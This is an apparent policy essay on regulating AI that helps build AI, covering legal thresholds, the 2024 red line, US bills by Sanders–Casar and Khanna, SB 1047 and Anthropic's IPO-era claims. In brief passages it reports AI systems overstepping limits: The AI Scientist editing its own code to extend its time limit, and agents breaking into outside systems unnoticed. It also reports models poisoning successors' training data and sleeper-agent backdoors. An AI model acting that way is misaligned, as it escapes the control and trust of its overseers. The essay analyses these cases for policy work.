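The table applies them to eight practices. The 2024 wording has two columns because the results depend on what counts as approval. In the first seven practices, a person starts the process and looks at the results without checking each step. In the eighth, someone launches the system and then leaves it alone. A sensible rule would cover that system but not routine tools. The difficult case is an agent that runs experiments on a question a person has set. One such agent is harmless, but thousands could produce the acceleration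 that worries supporters of regulation.

| Practice | 2024 wording, if starting a run is approval | 2024 wording, if approval requires understanding | Strong recursion | Twofold acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter search: a program tries many training settings and keeps the best | Outside | Inside, wrongly | Outside | Outside, as an older practice |
| Code completion in a training codebase | Outside | Inside if staff stop reading the code | Outside | Counts towards the total |
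| Neural architecture search: a program designs and tests model structures | Outside | Inside, wrongly | Outside | Outside, as an older practice |
| Training data written by a model | Outside | Inside, too broadly | Outside | Counts towards the total |
| AI feedback as a reward signal: one model grades another's answers during training | Outside | Inside, too broadly | Outside | Counts towards the total |
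| Chip or compiler code written by AI | Outside | Outside | Outside | Compiler gains count; chip gains may be missed |
| Agent runs experiments on a human's question | Outside, so missed at large scale | Inside, even at small scale | Outside, so missed at large scale | Counts towards the total |
| Loop trains a successor unsupervised | Missed | Inside | Inside, if the loop also makes the plan | Missed until the pace doubles |

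On the loose reading, the 2024 wording prohibits almost nothing. Even an unsupervised loop needs someone to launch it and give it computers, and a company could call that approval and assistance. The strict reading covers the loop, but it also covers ordinary machine learning, because researchers often know that one training setting scored better than another without knowing why. Bodkin and colleagues' exemption for a model's inner workings would put both kinds of search back outside the rule.

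Model-written data and AI feedback are harder cases, since nobody can read millions of training examples or gradings. Developers use both routinely, including for safety training, so a ban would be too broad. But Clymer and colleagues describe how a model with unwanted goals could use them to influence another model, by planting dangerous material in the data or failing to report bad behaviour. Requiring developers to sample and inspect the data would address this more directly than a ban.

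Chip and compiler code falls outside both readings because it changes the equipment that trains the model, not the model itself, though it can still speed up the whole loop. One interview participant used compiler optimisation as an example of how hard it is to say where self-improvement begins.

Strong recursion sorts the first six practices best, because none of them involves an AI system planning its successor. It also describes the outcome people fear most.

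Strong recursion has two weaknesses as a legal line. It misses the time society loses when people set every goal but agents do all the work, a danger Ball himself acknowledges. It is also easy to evade. If an AI system drafts three research plans each week and a manager picks one, the system is arguably not autonomous, even if she always picks the plan it ranks highest and removing her would change nothing.

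A professor in the interviews expected that once AI systems could run the full research cycle, the human would "become the bottleneck" and companies would try to remove people. A ban on strong recursion would then give companies a reason to keep a manager for appearances. Inspectors could ask how often she rejects the system's advice, but a company could have her reject one plan in ten just to meet a quota. Inspectors would have to judge real control by several signs, such as whether she can explain the plan and stop the run.

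The acceleration threshold applies to a company as a whole. It does not cover an unsupervised loop until the company's pace doubles, and code completion then counts toward the total speedup just as the loop does. The threshold is therefore a poor basis for banning techniques, though it may be a reasonable basis for company-wide duties such as better security.

The threshold also depends on a company's history. A startup founded this year has no earlier pace for a regulator to compare with, and a company that was already fast before AI helped has to move faster to reach the threshold. Anthropic's policy excludes acceleration that comes from growth in computing power, so gains from AI-designed chips might not count.

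### Whether anyone could tell that the pace had doubled

METR's central estimate for Anthropic was a doubling, but its range was about 1.3 to 3, so the company may not have passed the threshold. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the benchmark figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the scores, and that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies.

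Even METR's main benchmark result, a speed-up of 1.9 with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, is highly uncertain. If future measurements had proportionally similar errors, a regulator would need a measured speed-up of about 2.5 for the whole interval to lie above 2. To be equally confident that a company had not reached 2, the regulator would need a measurement below about 1.4. METR's 1.9 and Anthropic's own recent estimates all fall between 1.4 and 2.5.

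Better access to a company's data does not remove doubt about whether its models have crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic's August report, METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could be no more certain than that even with extensive internal data and several months of hindsight, and a regulator deciding in July would have known less.

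Drafters would also have to say whether researchers' productivity or the overall pace of AI progress must double. Cotra explains that a model's ability depends on both computing power and algorithms, so if computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. She estimates two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if it counts as much as their labour, their productivity must rise by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. On these assumptions, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up algorithmic progress by only about 1.4 times. A law that triggered when AI "doubles research productivity" would therefore apply far earlier than one that triggered when AI doubles the pace of progress.

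Deciding whether AI caused the speedup raises a similar problem. Anthropic's policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause of a doubled pace, but a stricter statute might require AI alone to have doubled it. By METR's central estimate, Anthropic would then be at 1.7 times, below the threshold, although nothing about the company had changed.

### Imprecise thresholds in law

Supporters of regulation can answer that law often works with imprecise thresholds. Drivers must take reasonable care, and no statute lists every careless act. Blood alcohol limits are exact, but they match the danger imperfectly because alcohol affects people differently. A closer example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. Bodkin and colleagues note that it requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' abilities and limits, but does not clearly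 specify how much understanding is enough.

This is a good reply to anyone who rejects every rule that lacks a perfect definition, but it is less convincing for a threshold on AI research. Courts gave "reasonable care" its meaning over many cases, but there are only a few frontier developers, and their methods may change before the first case ends. Bodkin and colleagues also point out that regulators certify nuclear operators by testing their knowledge of systems that engineers understand well, and engineers do not yet understand AI models that well. Precision also matters more as penalties grow. US courts are stricter about vague wording in criminal laws than in civil ones, because people need fair warning before the state can punish them.

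A legislature can decide in advance who bears the burden of proof. The scientists in Beijing put it on developers. A company with a measured speed-up of 1.9 would then have to be treated as over a twofold line, because it could not show that it was under. If the regulator had to prove that the company was over the line, the company could continue. With METR's margin of error, the effective threshold would be a measured speed-up of about 1.4 if developers bore the burden and about 2.5 if the regulator did.

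Putting the burden on the company is reasonable when crossing the line leads to an outside review or tighter security, because a mistaken finding would do fairly little harm. It is much harder to justify when the result is a ban, which could stop a company whose true speed-up was only 1.5 times. For the lighter duties, a legislature may not need an exact line. If strong security takes more than two years to build, as Clymer and colleagues believe, the duty to start building it has to apply well before a company's pace doubles, so no one would need to determine whether the speed-up is 1.5 times or 2.

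## Two US bills to ban self-improving or superintelligent AI

Members of the US Congress proposed two bans in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause work on the largest models. Representative Ro Khanna announced a Human Control Over AI Act, which would forbid AI from improving itself until federal safeguards exist. Both would impose criminal penalties for work that meets their definitions, so they are a good test of the objection that a rule against AI research automation would cover too much.

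### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September. Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Both were still in committee after the November elections. According to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026), Democrats won both chambers, which would improve the bill's prospects. But the sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress begins in January, and President Trump, who says he will encourage superintelligence, would probably veto it.

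The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Three weeks earlier, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* used a wider definition, which included AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and AI that someone could easily modify to do so.

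The later definition is better, because the earlier one would cover a model that merely equals people at many kinds of office work. But the later one is still vague. "Human" could mean a typical adult or the best specialist in each field, and current models already beat a typical adult on many written tests. Whether a model exceeds people in "most" domains also depends on how a court divides up human abilities, since a list of school subjects might give a different answer from a list of occupations.

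The temporary pause would affect companies much sooner than the ban. It applies to "advanced" AI, which The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) describes as systems whose training took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold each year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system (train a finished model further for a particular job), or deploy one that was not already public. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold, but to trigger extra duties such as testing and incident reporting.

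Renting enough Nvidia H100 chips for 10^25 operations would cost roughly $14 million, assuming the chips run at 40% of their peak speed and rent for $2 an hour each. Frontier developers spend far more than that on a model, but a well-funded start-up could afford it.

The pause would last until the new department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Federal agencies routinely have vacancies, so the pause could last for years if the staffing condition were read literally, and a president who liked the pause could prolong it by leaving posts empty. After the pause, companies would submit plans before developing a model and obtain final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

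The ban on superintelligence and the pause both apply whether or not AI systems do the research. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar nevertheless says that the bill targets recursive self-improvement and would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". The relevant provision appears to be a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

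Like the 2024 red line, this provision would forbid an ability instead of an act, which makes the item about deception especially broad. A chatbot that can bluff in a card game can deceive people, so a literal reading would cover models that millions of people already use. The sponsors evidently mean something narrower, since Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and praised the technology's medical uses.

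Company decision-makers, and individuals who don't work for a company, could face up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). The Standard reports that others could face a 10-year ban from the industry. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk (2026) explains as forced dissolution and the permanent end of its business.

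### Khanna's proposal

Khanna's bill is harder to assess because no text or bill number appears to be public. He summarized it for CNBC in late September. Stan (2026) describes its contents in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, but notes that The Next Web, which published the article, had not seen the bill. In December, Khanna still listed a global pause on self-improving AI among his principles for a treaty with China, according to EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*.

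According to Stan, the bill would ban models that "recursively self-improve" or that change, "on their own", their central goals or the mechanisms for containing them and shutting them down. The ban would last until the government had safeguards in place and a new agency had given its approval. That agency would license the training and deployment of models, write safety rules and set standards for kill switches and isolated test environments. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier developer and report directly to the agency. Companies would also need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

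Employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorised system. The "knowingly" standard protects people who make honest mistakes better than the Sanders–Casar standard of recklessness, which usually means being aware of a serious risk and ignoring it. The rule on disabling safeguards would need an exception for testing, because safety researchers often switch off a model's refusals to find out what it could do without them.

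The main ambiguity is what "recursively self-improve" means. IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* quotes the definition Khanna gave on television, "AI that isn't being trained anymore by human beings". He added that nobody can build such a system today. Under that definition, which is close to Dean Ball's "strong recursion", the ban would stop nothing that developers now do. If "recursively self-improve" covered any AI system that helps to build its successor, Anthropic would need the agency's approval for much of its daily work. The phrase "on their own" might limit the whole ban to unsupervised systems, or it might limit only the part about objectives and controls.

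### Who would need permission

The table applies both proposals to four parties. It assumes that the press releases and news reports describe them accurately.

| Party | Sanders–Casar, during the pause | Sanders–Casar, after the pause | Khanna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No training, modification or fine-tuning of large models | Needs authorisation to develop a large model and approval to release it | Needs licences, resident auditors and insurance |
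| University group | May build small models, but may not alter a large open one | Probably needs permission to alter a large model | Probably needs no licence, but the ban might apply |
| Start-up releasing open models | Depends on the size of its model and of any model it builds on | Needs authorisation to distribute a large model | Unclear |
| Firm tuning a model with AI-written code | Depends on the size of the model, not on who wrote the code | Probably needs permission if the model is large | Probably outside, unless the ban has its broadest meaning |

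Both proposals would cover frontier developers, but the Sanders–Casar pause might slow research automation less than its sponsors expect. The small models that developers use for most experiments fall below its threshold of 10^25 operations, so AI agents could keep running experiments during the pause. A company could apply their findings in its first large training run after the pause. Only the ban on precursor characteristics might prevent this, by outlawing the agents.

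The pause could also stop a company from repairing its products. If users discover that a released model will help with a cyberattack, retraining it to refuse would count as modifying it. The new department could order such a repair, since Tom's Guide says it would have the power to order changes to dangerous systems, but the pause applies before the department is fully running.

A university group would rarely train a model with $14 million of computing power, but it might well download one. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download. A researcher who fine-tuned it for an afternoon on a few rented chips would be fine-tuning an advanced system. Changing the model's internal numbers to study its "personas", as in the research question that Kirgis and colleagues gave to an AI agent, might also count as fine-tuning. Observing the model without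 altering it would presumably remain lawful.

To comply, the group would have to find out how much computing power went into every model it used, but many developers do not publish that figure. A doctoral student who suspected that a model exceeded the computing threshold and used it anyway could be reckless. No published account of either bill mentions an exemption for academic work.

The open-model start-up would face the same question about size, and another problem once it published its model. It could not recall copies that other people had downloaded, so it could not obey an order to modify the model or make it inoperative everywhere. The sponsors' first definition of superintelligence would have been especially dangerous for such a company, because it covered systems that others could easily modify into superintelligence, and published models are easy to modify. Khanna's agency would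 focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, which suggests that small companies would not need a licence. But those names may only be examples, and his ban on self-improvement might have no size limit.

The last case is the least dangerous. Suppose an insurer adapts an open model to sort claims and has a coding assistant write the training script. The Sanders–Casar pause would allow this with a small model but not with a large one, whether AI or the insurer's staff wrote the script. Under Khanna's proposal, it might matter that AI wrote the script. His televised definition would not cover this case, because a person chose the model and set its purpose. But if the insurer used the assistant to tune a copy of the model that powers it, a broad ban might treat this as AI improving itself.

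### Using AI to improve AI

Dean Ball objects that lawmakers who fear losing control over AI development may mistake an ordinary method, the use of AI in that development, for the danger and forbid it. In Hyperdimensional, he compares the debate to the climate movement, which in his view began by opposing carbon emissions and ended up suspicious of growth and energy use in general. Most uses of AI in AI development have nothing to do with losing control, including the routine practices that the 2024 red line could catch.

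This argument applies fully to the ban on precursor characteristics and to the broad reading of Khanna's bill, because those depend on what an AI system does or could do to itself or other AI. It doesn't apply to the Sanders–Casar pause, which is too broad in a different way because it would stop ordinary human work on large models as well as automated work.

Ball also argues that a ban would damage AI safety. He says every frontier developer relies on AI to monitor its agents for misbehaviour, strengthen its internal security and help with research on how models work and how to make them behave. Without these tools, he writes, the path to safe AI would become "far rockier, perhaps impossible". Ball works for OpenAI, which both bills would restrict, but his account of how developers use AI matches what Anthropic has published.

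The pause would affect some kinds of safety work more than others. Monitoring could mostly continue. A model that reads other models' activity logs and flags suspicious behaviour does not improve any model, and a developer could use an already public model for the job. But the developer could not fine-tune a large model into a better monitor. Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal numbers produce its behaviour, could partly continue, since researchers could still observe large models.

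The pause would stop developers from training large models to behave better. Claude Sonnet 5's work on correcting an early version of Opus 4.8 would have been illegal if Opus 4.8 took more than 10^25 operations to train, which is very likely. The ban on systems that can deceive humans could also forbid safety experiments that require building a deceptive model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), for example, Anthropic researchers trained models to hide harmful behaviour until a trigger appeared, and found that standard safety training did not remove it.

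Supporters of a pause can answer that it would also delay the stronger models that make such research urgent. Human researchers would have time to catch up and plenty of existing models to study. This is a good answer to Ball's claim that safety might become impossible, because that claim assumes models keep getting stronger. It does not help with faults in models already in use.

The answer is also much weaker for Khanna's proposal. His agency could license a company to train a larger model while the ban still prevented AI systems from helping to build it. If the ban were read broadly, models would keep improving through human research and more chips, but safety researchers would lose some of their best tools. Banning only the method could therefore be worse for safety than either a full pause or no ban.

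The ban would have other drawbacks. Ball points out that when an AI system finds a software flaw, the flaw already existed and a hostile government might already know about it. Defenders who could not use the system would remain exposed to anyone who could. How much this matters depends on whether defenders would repair the flaws faster than attackers exploited them, which a general argument cannot settle.

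### Open research and the dispute over SB 1047

Much automated AI research is public. In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners released The AI Scientist, a program that uses existing language models to propose a machine-learning idea, write the code, run the experiments, draft a paper and review it. They reported a cost of less than $15 a paper and published the code. The experiments used very small models, and many of the papers were poor. A later version wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop at a major machine-learning conference.

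The AI Scientist shows how hard the reported definitions are to apply. It does not train the language model that runs it, so it does not improve itself in Khanna's televised sense. But it does fit Casar's description of AI developing new AI in place of humans, though the AI it develops is tiny. It might also count as modifying its own functions. When one experiment exceeded the program's time limit, The AI Scientist tried to edit its own code to extend the limit. A drafter would have to say whether "functions" means a model's internal numbers, the software around it or the permissions it has.

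If the definition included such software, a ban could reach anyone who ran it, including students, and perhaps people who published improvements to it. A ban on publishing code would also raise free speech questions. Enforcement would do little good, because the code is already on computers around the world. The sponsors can fairly say they have no interest in prosecuting a student who trains a toy model, but a person facing 20 years in prison needs that assurance in the text of the law.

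California had a similar argument in 2024 over SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, undergo audits and keep the ability to shut their models down. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Opponents included Meta, start-up investors and academics such as Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who warned that the bill would harm open-source development and university research. Their main complaint was that a developer who publishes a model cannot shut down other people's copies or foresee how people will use them.

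The legislature amended the bill to address much of this complaint. The final version required developers to be able to shut down only the copies under their own control. Anyone who spent more than $10 million and a large amount of computing power on fine-tuning a model would become responsible for the new version. The amendments did not end the opposition, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous.

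SB 1047 shows that careful drafting can protect much open research. The Sanders–Casar bill, as reported, has neither of the two amendments. Its threshold is ten times lower, it sets no minimum cost, and it treats a small amount of fine-tuning like a large one. Being covered by it also has heavier consequences, since SB 1047 would have let developers continue to train models. SB 1047's history is also discouraging for supporters of size limits, because critics attacked the bill for covering too much and Newsom vetoed it partly for covering too little.

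### Size thresholds

The simplest reply to the overbreadth objection is a threshold that limits the law to the largest developers. A student's project would then be exempt even if it met the definition of self-improvement.

The AI Kill Switch Act, by Democratic Representative Ted Lieu and Republican Representative Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to slow or shut down their models if the Department of Homeland Security orders it. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, it would cover systems whose computing power would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices, but only if the company operates the system, offers it to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt.

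Of the four parties in the table, only the frontier developer would be subject to this law. The start-up would be exempt on revenue alone, and a company that only published its models, without running them for customers, would be exempt whatever its size. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2025 uses a simpler limit of 10^26 operations, according to Congress Docket. That limit would still exempt nearly all universities and small firms.

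Any fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as software becomes more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues discuss two main rates of improvement, threefold and tenfold a year. At the threefold rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take 10^24 in about two years, and renting the chips would cost about $1.4 million. At the tenfold rate, this would happen in one year. To cover every model with today's frontier abilities, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold repeatedly, until it included universities and small start-ups.

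Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the department could make this adjustment annually, but it would have to choose between the two errors each time. The Kill Switch Act's $100 million limit moves the wrong way, because that sum buys more operations as chips become cheaper. A model with a given training run could therefore fall outside the law without having become any safer.

Some methods already get around thresholds based on the number of training operations. Small groups can download a large model and add abilities with a little extra training. They can also use distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's answers, to get some of the large model's ability with far less computing power. The thresholds also don't depend on how many copies of a model a company runs, so a developer could train a model with just under 10^25 operations and use thousands of copies of it for research.

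The Sanders–Casar bill covers the first of these methods because its pause applies to any fine-tuning of a large model, but the same provision would also stop the university group and the insurer. Exempting small modifications could let dangerous ones through. Without an exemption, officials would have to police thousands of harmless projects, and they could not easily detect work on a downloaded model anyway.

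How serious the leak is depends on the danger the law addresses. The leak is serious if lawmakers worry about models that can hack or help with biological weapons, because an ability that spreads easily can do harm on a few computers. A threshold works better against runaway research. A research method is easy to copy, but running the equivalent of millions of researchers takes an enormous number of chips, which few companies have. A small group might discover an important improvement, but it would need a large company's computers to turn it into an intelligence explosion.

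A limit on a company's total computing power for AI research would address the second worry better than a limit on each model. It would cover the computing used by the thousands of agents as well as by the final training run, and no university would come close to reaching it. Companies might divide their computing between subsidiaries, but governments already deal with this tactic in tax and competition law.

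### Exemptions

Lawmakers could also exempt academic research, safety research or work that a person has approved. An academic exemption would fix the university case with little downside, provided it did not cover projects that a company funds and then uses. The Kill Switch Act already has an academic exemption, and adding similar wording to the other bills would be simple.

Safety research is harder to exempt because companies could describe other projects as safety research, and Ball notes that genuine interpretability and alignment research can improve a model's abilities as well as its behaviour. A narrower exemption would cover only specific acts, such as retraining a released model to refuse dangerous requests, and would require the company to show that the model gained no dangerous abilities in the process.

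Exempting human-approved work would protect most routine practices from a ban, including the insurer's. It might also remove most of the ban's effect, because a manager at a frontier company could approve a month of automated experiments with one signature. Khanna's proposal partly avoids this problem by having the agency decide. That is safer than trusting companies to approve their own work, but it requires officials who can evaluate research that the researchers themselves may barely understand.

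### Whether recent incidents justify a pause

The sponsors argue that AI companies have already lost control of their systems. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, cites cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems. It says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what more than 1,000 of its agents had done in July. It also cites promises by OpenAI and Meta to stop development if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely, and a similar commitment that Anthropic made in 2023.

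Employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Their support makes it harder to dismiss the bill as the work of people who do not understand the technology. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that shares the sponsors' concern, praised their effort but declined to endorse the ban. Its chief executive called for "a more measured approach".

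The incidents are strong evidence that companies cannot reliably contain their agents or quickly notice when agents escape, but they are not evidence of self-improvement. The agents were taking part in cybersecurity tests, and MeriTalk attributes Meta's case to a misconfigured test environment. The obvious remedies are better isolation, faster detection and outside inspection of both. The incidents justify a pause only if companies cannot make these changes while they continue to train models, or will not make them unless the law stops their work.

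The second possibility is worth taking seriously, because companies in a race have reason to postpone expensive security work. A narrower pause could also give them an incentive to do that work. A law could suspend a company's internal use of agents after a serious escape until outside inspectors had confirmed the repairs. The suspension would apply to companies that had failed to contain their agents, but not to a university that had never run a dangerous one.

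As another alternative, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested on 30 November a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Casar replied that blog posts were nice but laws were better, and called again for a ban. Anthropic would be subject to the rule, and Amodei might prefer a short delay to a long pause for commercial reasons.

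The proposal still has an advantage over both bills, because it would restrict what a company does with a new frontier model at the stage where research automation could speed up the next one, while leaving universities, small firms and older models alone. It would also give testers two or three months to find out whether a model escapes or deceives before it helps develop other models. Its weakness is that the wait would end whether or not the tests found anything, unless the law also let a regulator extend it.

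## Anthropic's claims about self-improvement before its stock listing

Amodei proposed his waiting period eleven days after Anthropic first sold shares to the public. In the months before the sale, the company had repeatedly warned that AI might soon build its own successors. Some critics regard those warnings as advertising. If they are right, lawmakers have less reason to treat AI research automation as a separate danger, because much of the case for doing so comes from what Anthropic has said about itself.

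### From the June essay to the first day of trading

In early May, Anthropic's in-house institute published a research agenda describing signs that AI was speeding up its own development. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the document in which a company describes its business and risks before selling shares in the United States. Three days later, it published *When AI builds itself*.

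Press reports made the essay sound bolder than it was. Fortune (2026) wrote that the company was urging an industrywide pause. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that Clark considered recursive self-improvement the likely next step. In the essay, Clark and his co-author Marina Favaro asked only for the world to have the option to slow down or pause. They expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. They thought the evidence pointed towards heavy automation in which people still set the direction of research and judge the results.

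Some of the essay's evidence was also weaker than it looked, although Anthropic disclosed the weaknesses. In one test, the company took 129 moments from real research sessions and had Claude models suggest the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. But Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It reported in a footnote that on 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the judging model preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

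Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, called the essay a "bait and switch", Tom's Hardware reported. He argued that Anthropic had shown faster coding under human direction, not a system improving itself. This is a fair complaint about the title, but Anthropic wrote near the beginning of the text that it had not reached self-improvement and might never do so.

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Campaigners later quoted this line against him in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with his call for a slower pace, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what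 regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Five days later Anthropic announced that Claude led 26% of its research, and within another week it released Claude Opus 5.5. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* mentioned both alongside the call to slow down.

Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October. According to Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’*, the company warned that using AI in its research might make its models advance faster than its safety measures. It added that its ability to measure the pace of this acceleration was limited and that much of its evidence came from "lagging indicators". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to achieve recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

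According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic also said in the filing that Claude writes over 90% of the company's code. The June figure was over 80%, but the share may not have grown. In a footnote to the June essay, Anthropic explained that its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure covered only code merged into production.

In the version of 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its policy threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR published its assessment three days later. In a new version on 10 November, Anthropic treated the threshold as already met, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian article based on a Gizmodo report. This would match Cotra's conclusion. But according to the article, the policy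 covers expected as well as observed acceleration, so the new wording does not necessarily mean that Anthropic had measured a doubling.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November in the largest stock market debut on record. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued the combined stake of its seven founders at nearly $150 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

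### The argument that the warnings are hype

The hype objection combines three claims: that warnings about AI's power help companies sell it, that a special law would lend those warnings official support, and that the resulting rules would hurt smaller rivals more than the companies that asked for them. Not all critics make all three, and some of the claims could be true without the others.

Most critics of Anthropic point to the timing of its warnings. Salvaggio calls the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom and discusses METR's findings alongside the planned share sale. A TheStreet article in the Miami Herald says that Anthropic's safety message and its growth "run on the same calendar". *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, on techtrenches.dev, notes that the company raised money, filed to go public and then warned that its technology might be too dangerous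 to keep building. Saanya Ojha's *The Capitalist's Conscience* says that sceptics read the June essay as "safety theater" that makes the market for AI look enormous.

Better evidence comes from companies that used self-improvement as a selling point. In 2023, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic promised investors a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching" in a leaked presentation. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax marketed its M2.7 model in March 2026 as "self-evolving". The technology analyst Michael Spencer, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, noticed that the latest very large early funding rounds had gone to start-ups working on self-improvement. These companies evidently expect customers and investors to like self-improvement, so a warning about it could also attract buyers.

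A law could strengthen that effect. If Congress put AI research automation in the same class as biological weapons, a developer could cite the statute as proof that its product was extraordinarily powerful. Sellers of medical devices similarly advertise that they have registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, although registration doesn't mean the agency has approved their products.

Fixed costs burden smaller rivals more. Suppose a mandatory audit costs $10 million a year. Anthropic had revenue of about $35 billion in the twelve months to September, so it would spend about 0.03% of its revenue on the audit. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend half of its revenue. There is a precedent in tobacco. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate cigarettes. Its smaller rivals complained that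 restrictions on advertising would protect the market leader.

### Criti-hype

Critics can also help a company market its product if they accept its claims about what the product does and dispute only whether that is good or bad. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, called this "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. For example, a critic who warns that targeted advertising can control people's minds repeats what advertising companies would like their customers to believe.

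The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, publicised a statement on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement condemned the company's "reckless bid for technological dominance". The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, Nobel laureates and founders of xAI and Hugging Face. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic of warning the public about human extinction while boasting to investors that self-improvement was its competitive advantage.

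The Future of Life Institute told readers that the filing showed the recursive loop "in full swing". That is a stronger claim than the one it quoted from Anthropic, that the company might soon meet a threshold for acceleration. Investors who believed the institute's claim would have had more reason to buy the shares.

Tegmark and his colleagues believe the danger is real and want a binding law against it, so their complaint is about Anthropic's conduct. The journalist Eoin Higgins argues the opposite in *Hyster-AI* (2026), describing fears of all-powerful AI as panic with no basis in reality. He avoids criti-hype by rejecting the seller's claims, but he then needs evidence that they are false. METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which makes it difficult to dismiss all the claims.

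### What the motive can and cannot prove

A company with a reason to exaggerate may still be telling the truth, but its statements are weaker evidence. If Anthropic would have published the June essay whether or not its research was speeding up, the essay does little to show whether it was, and lawmakers need other evidence.

Any increase in Anthropic's value from the warnings is hard to see. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that prospective investors thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion in early October. They lowered the estimate to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and to $1.2–1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. Anthropic and METR were publishing their most dramatic statements during the same weeks. The warnings might still have kept the estimates from dropping further. At the close of the first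 day of trading, the market valued Anthropic at about 37 times its revenue for the previous year, so its price depended heavily on what investors believed about the future.

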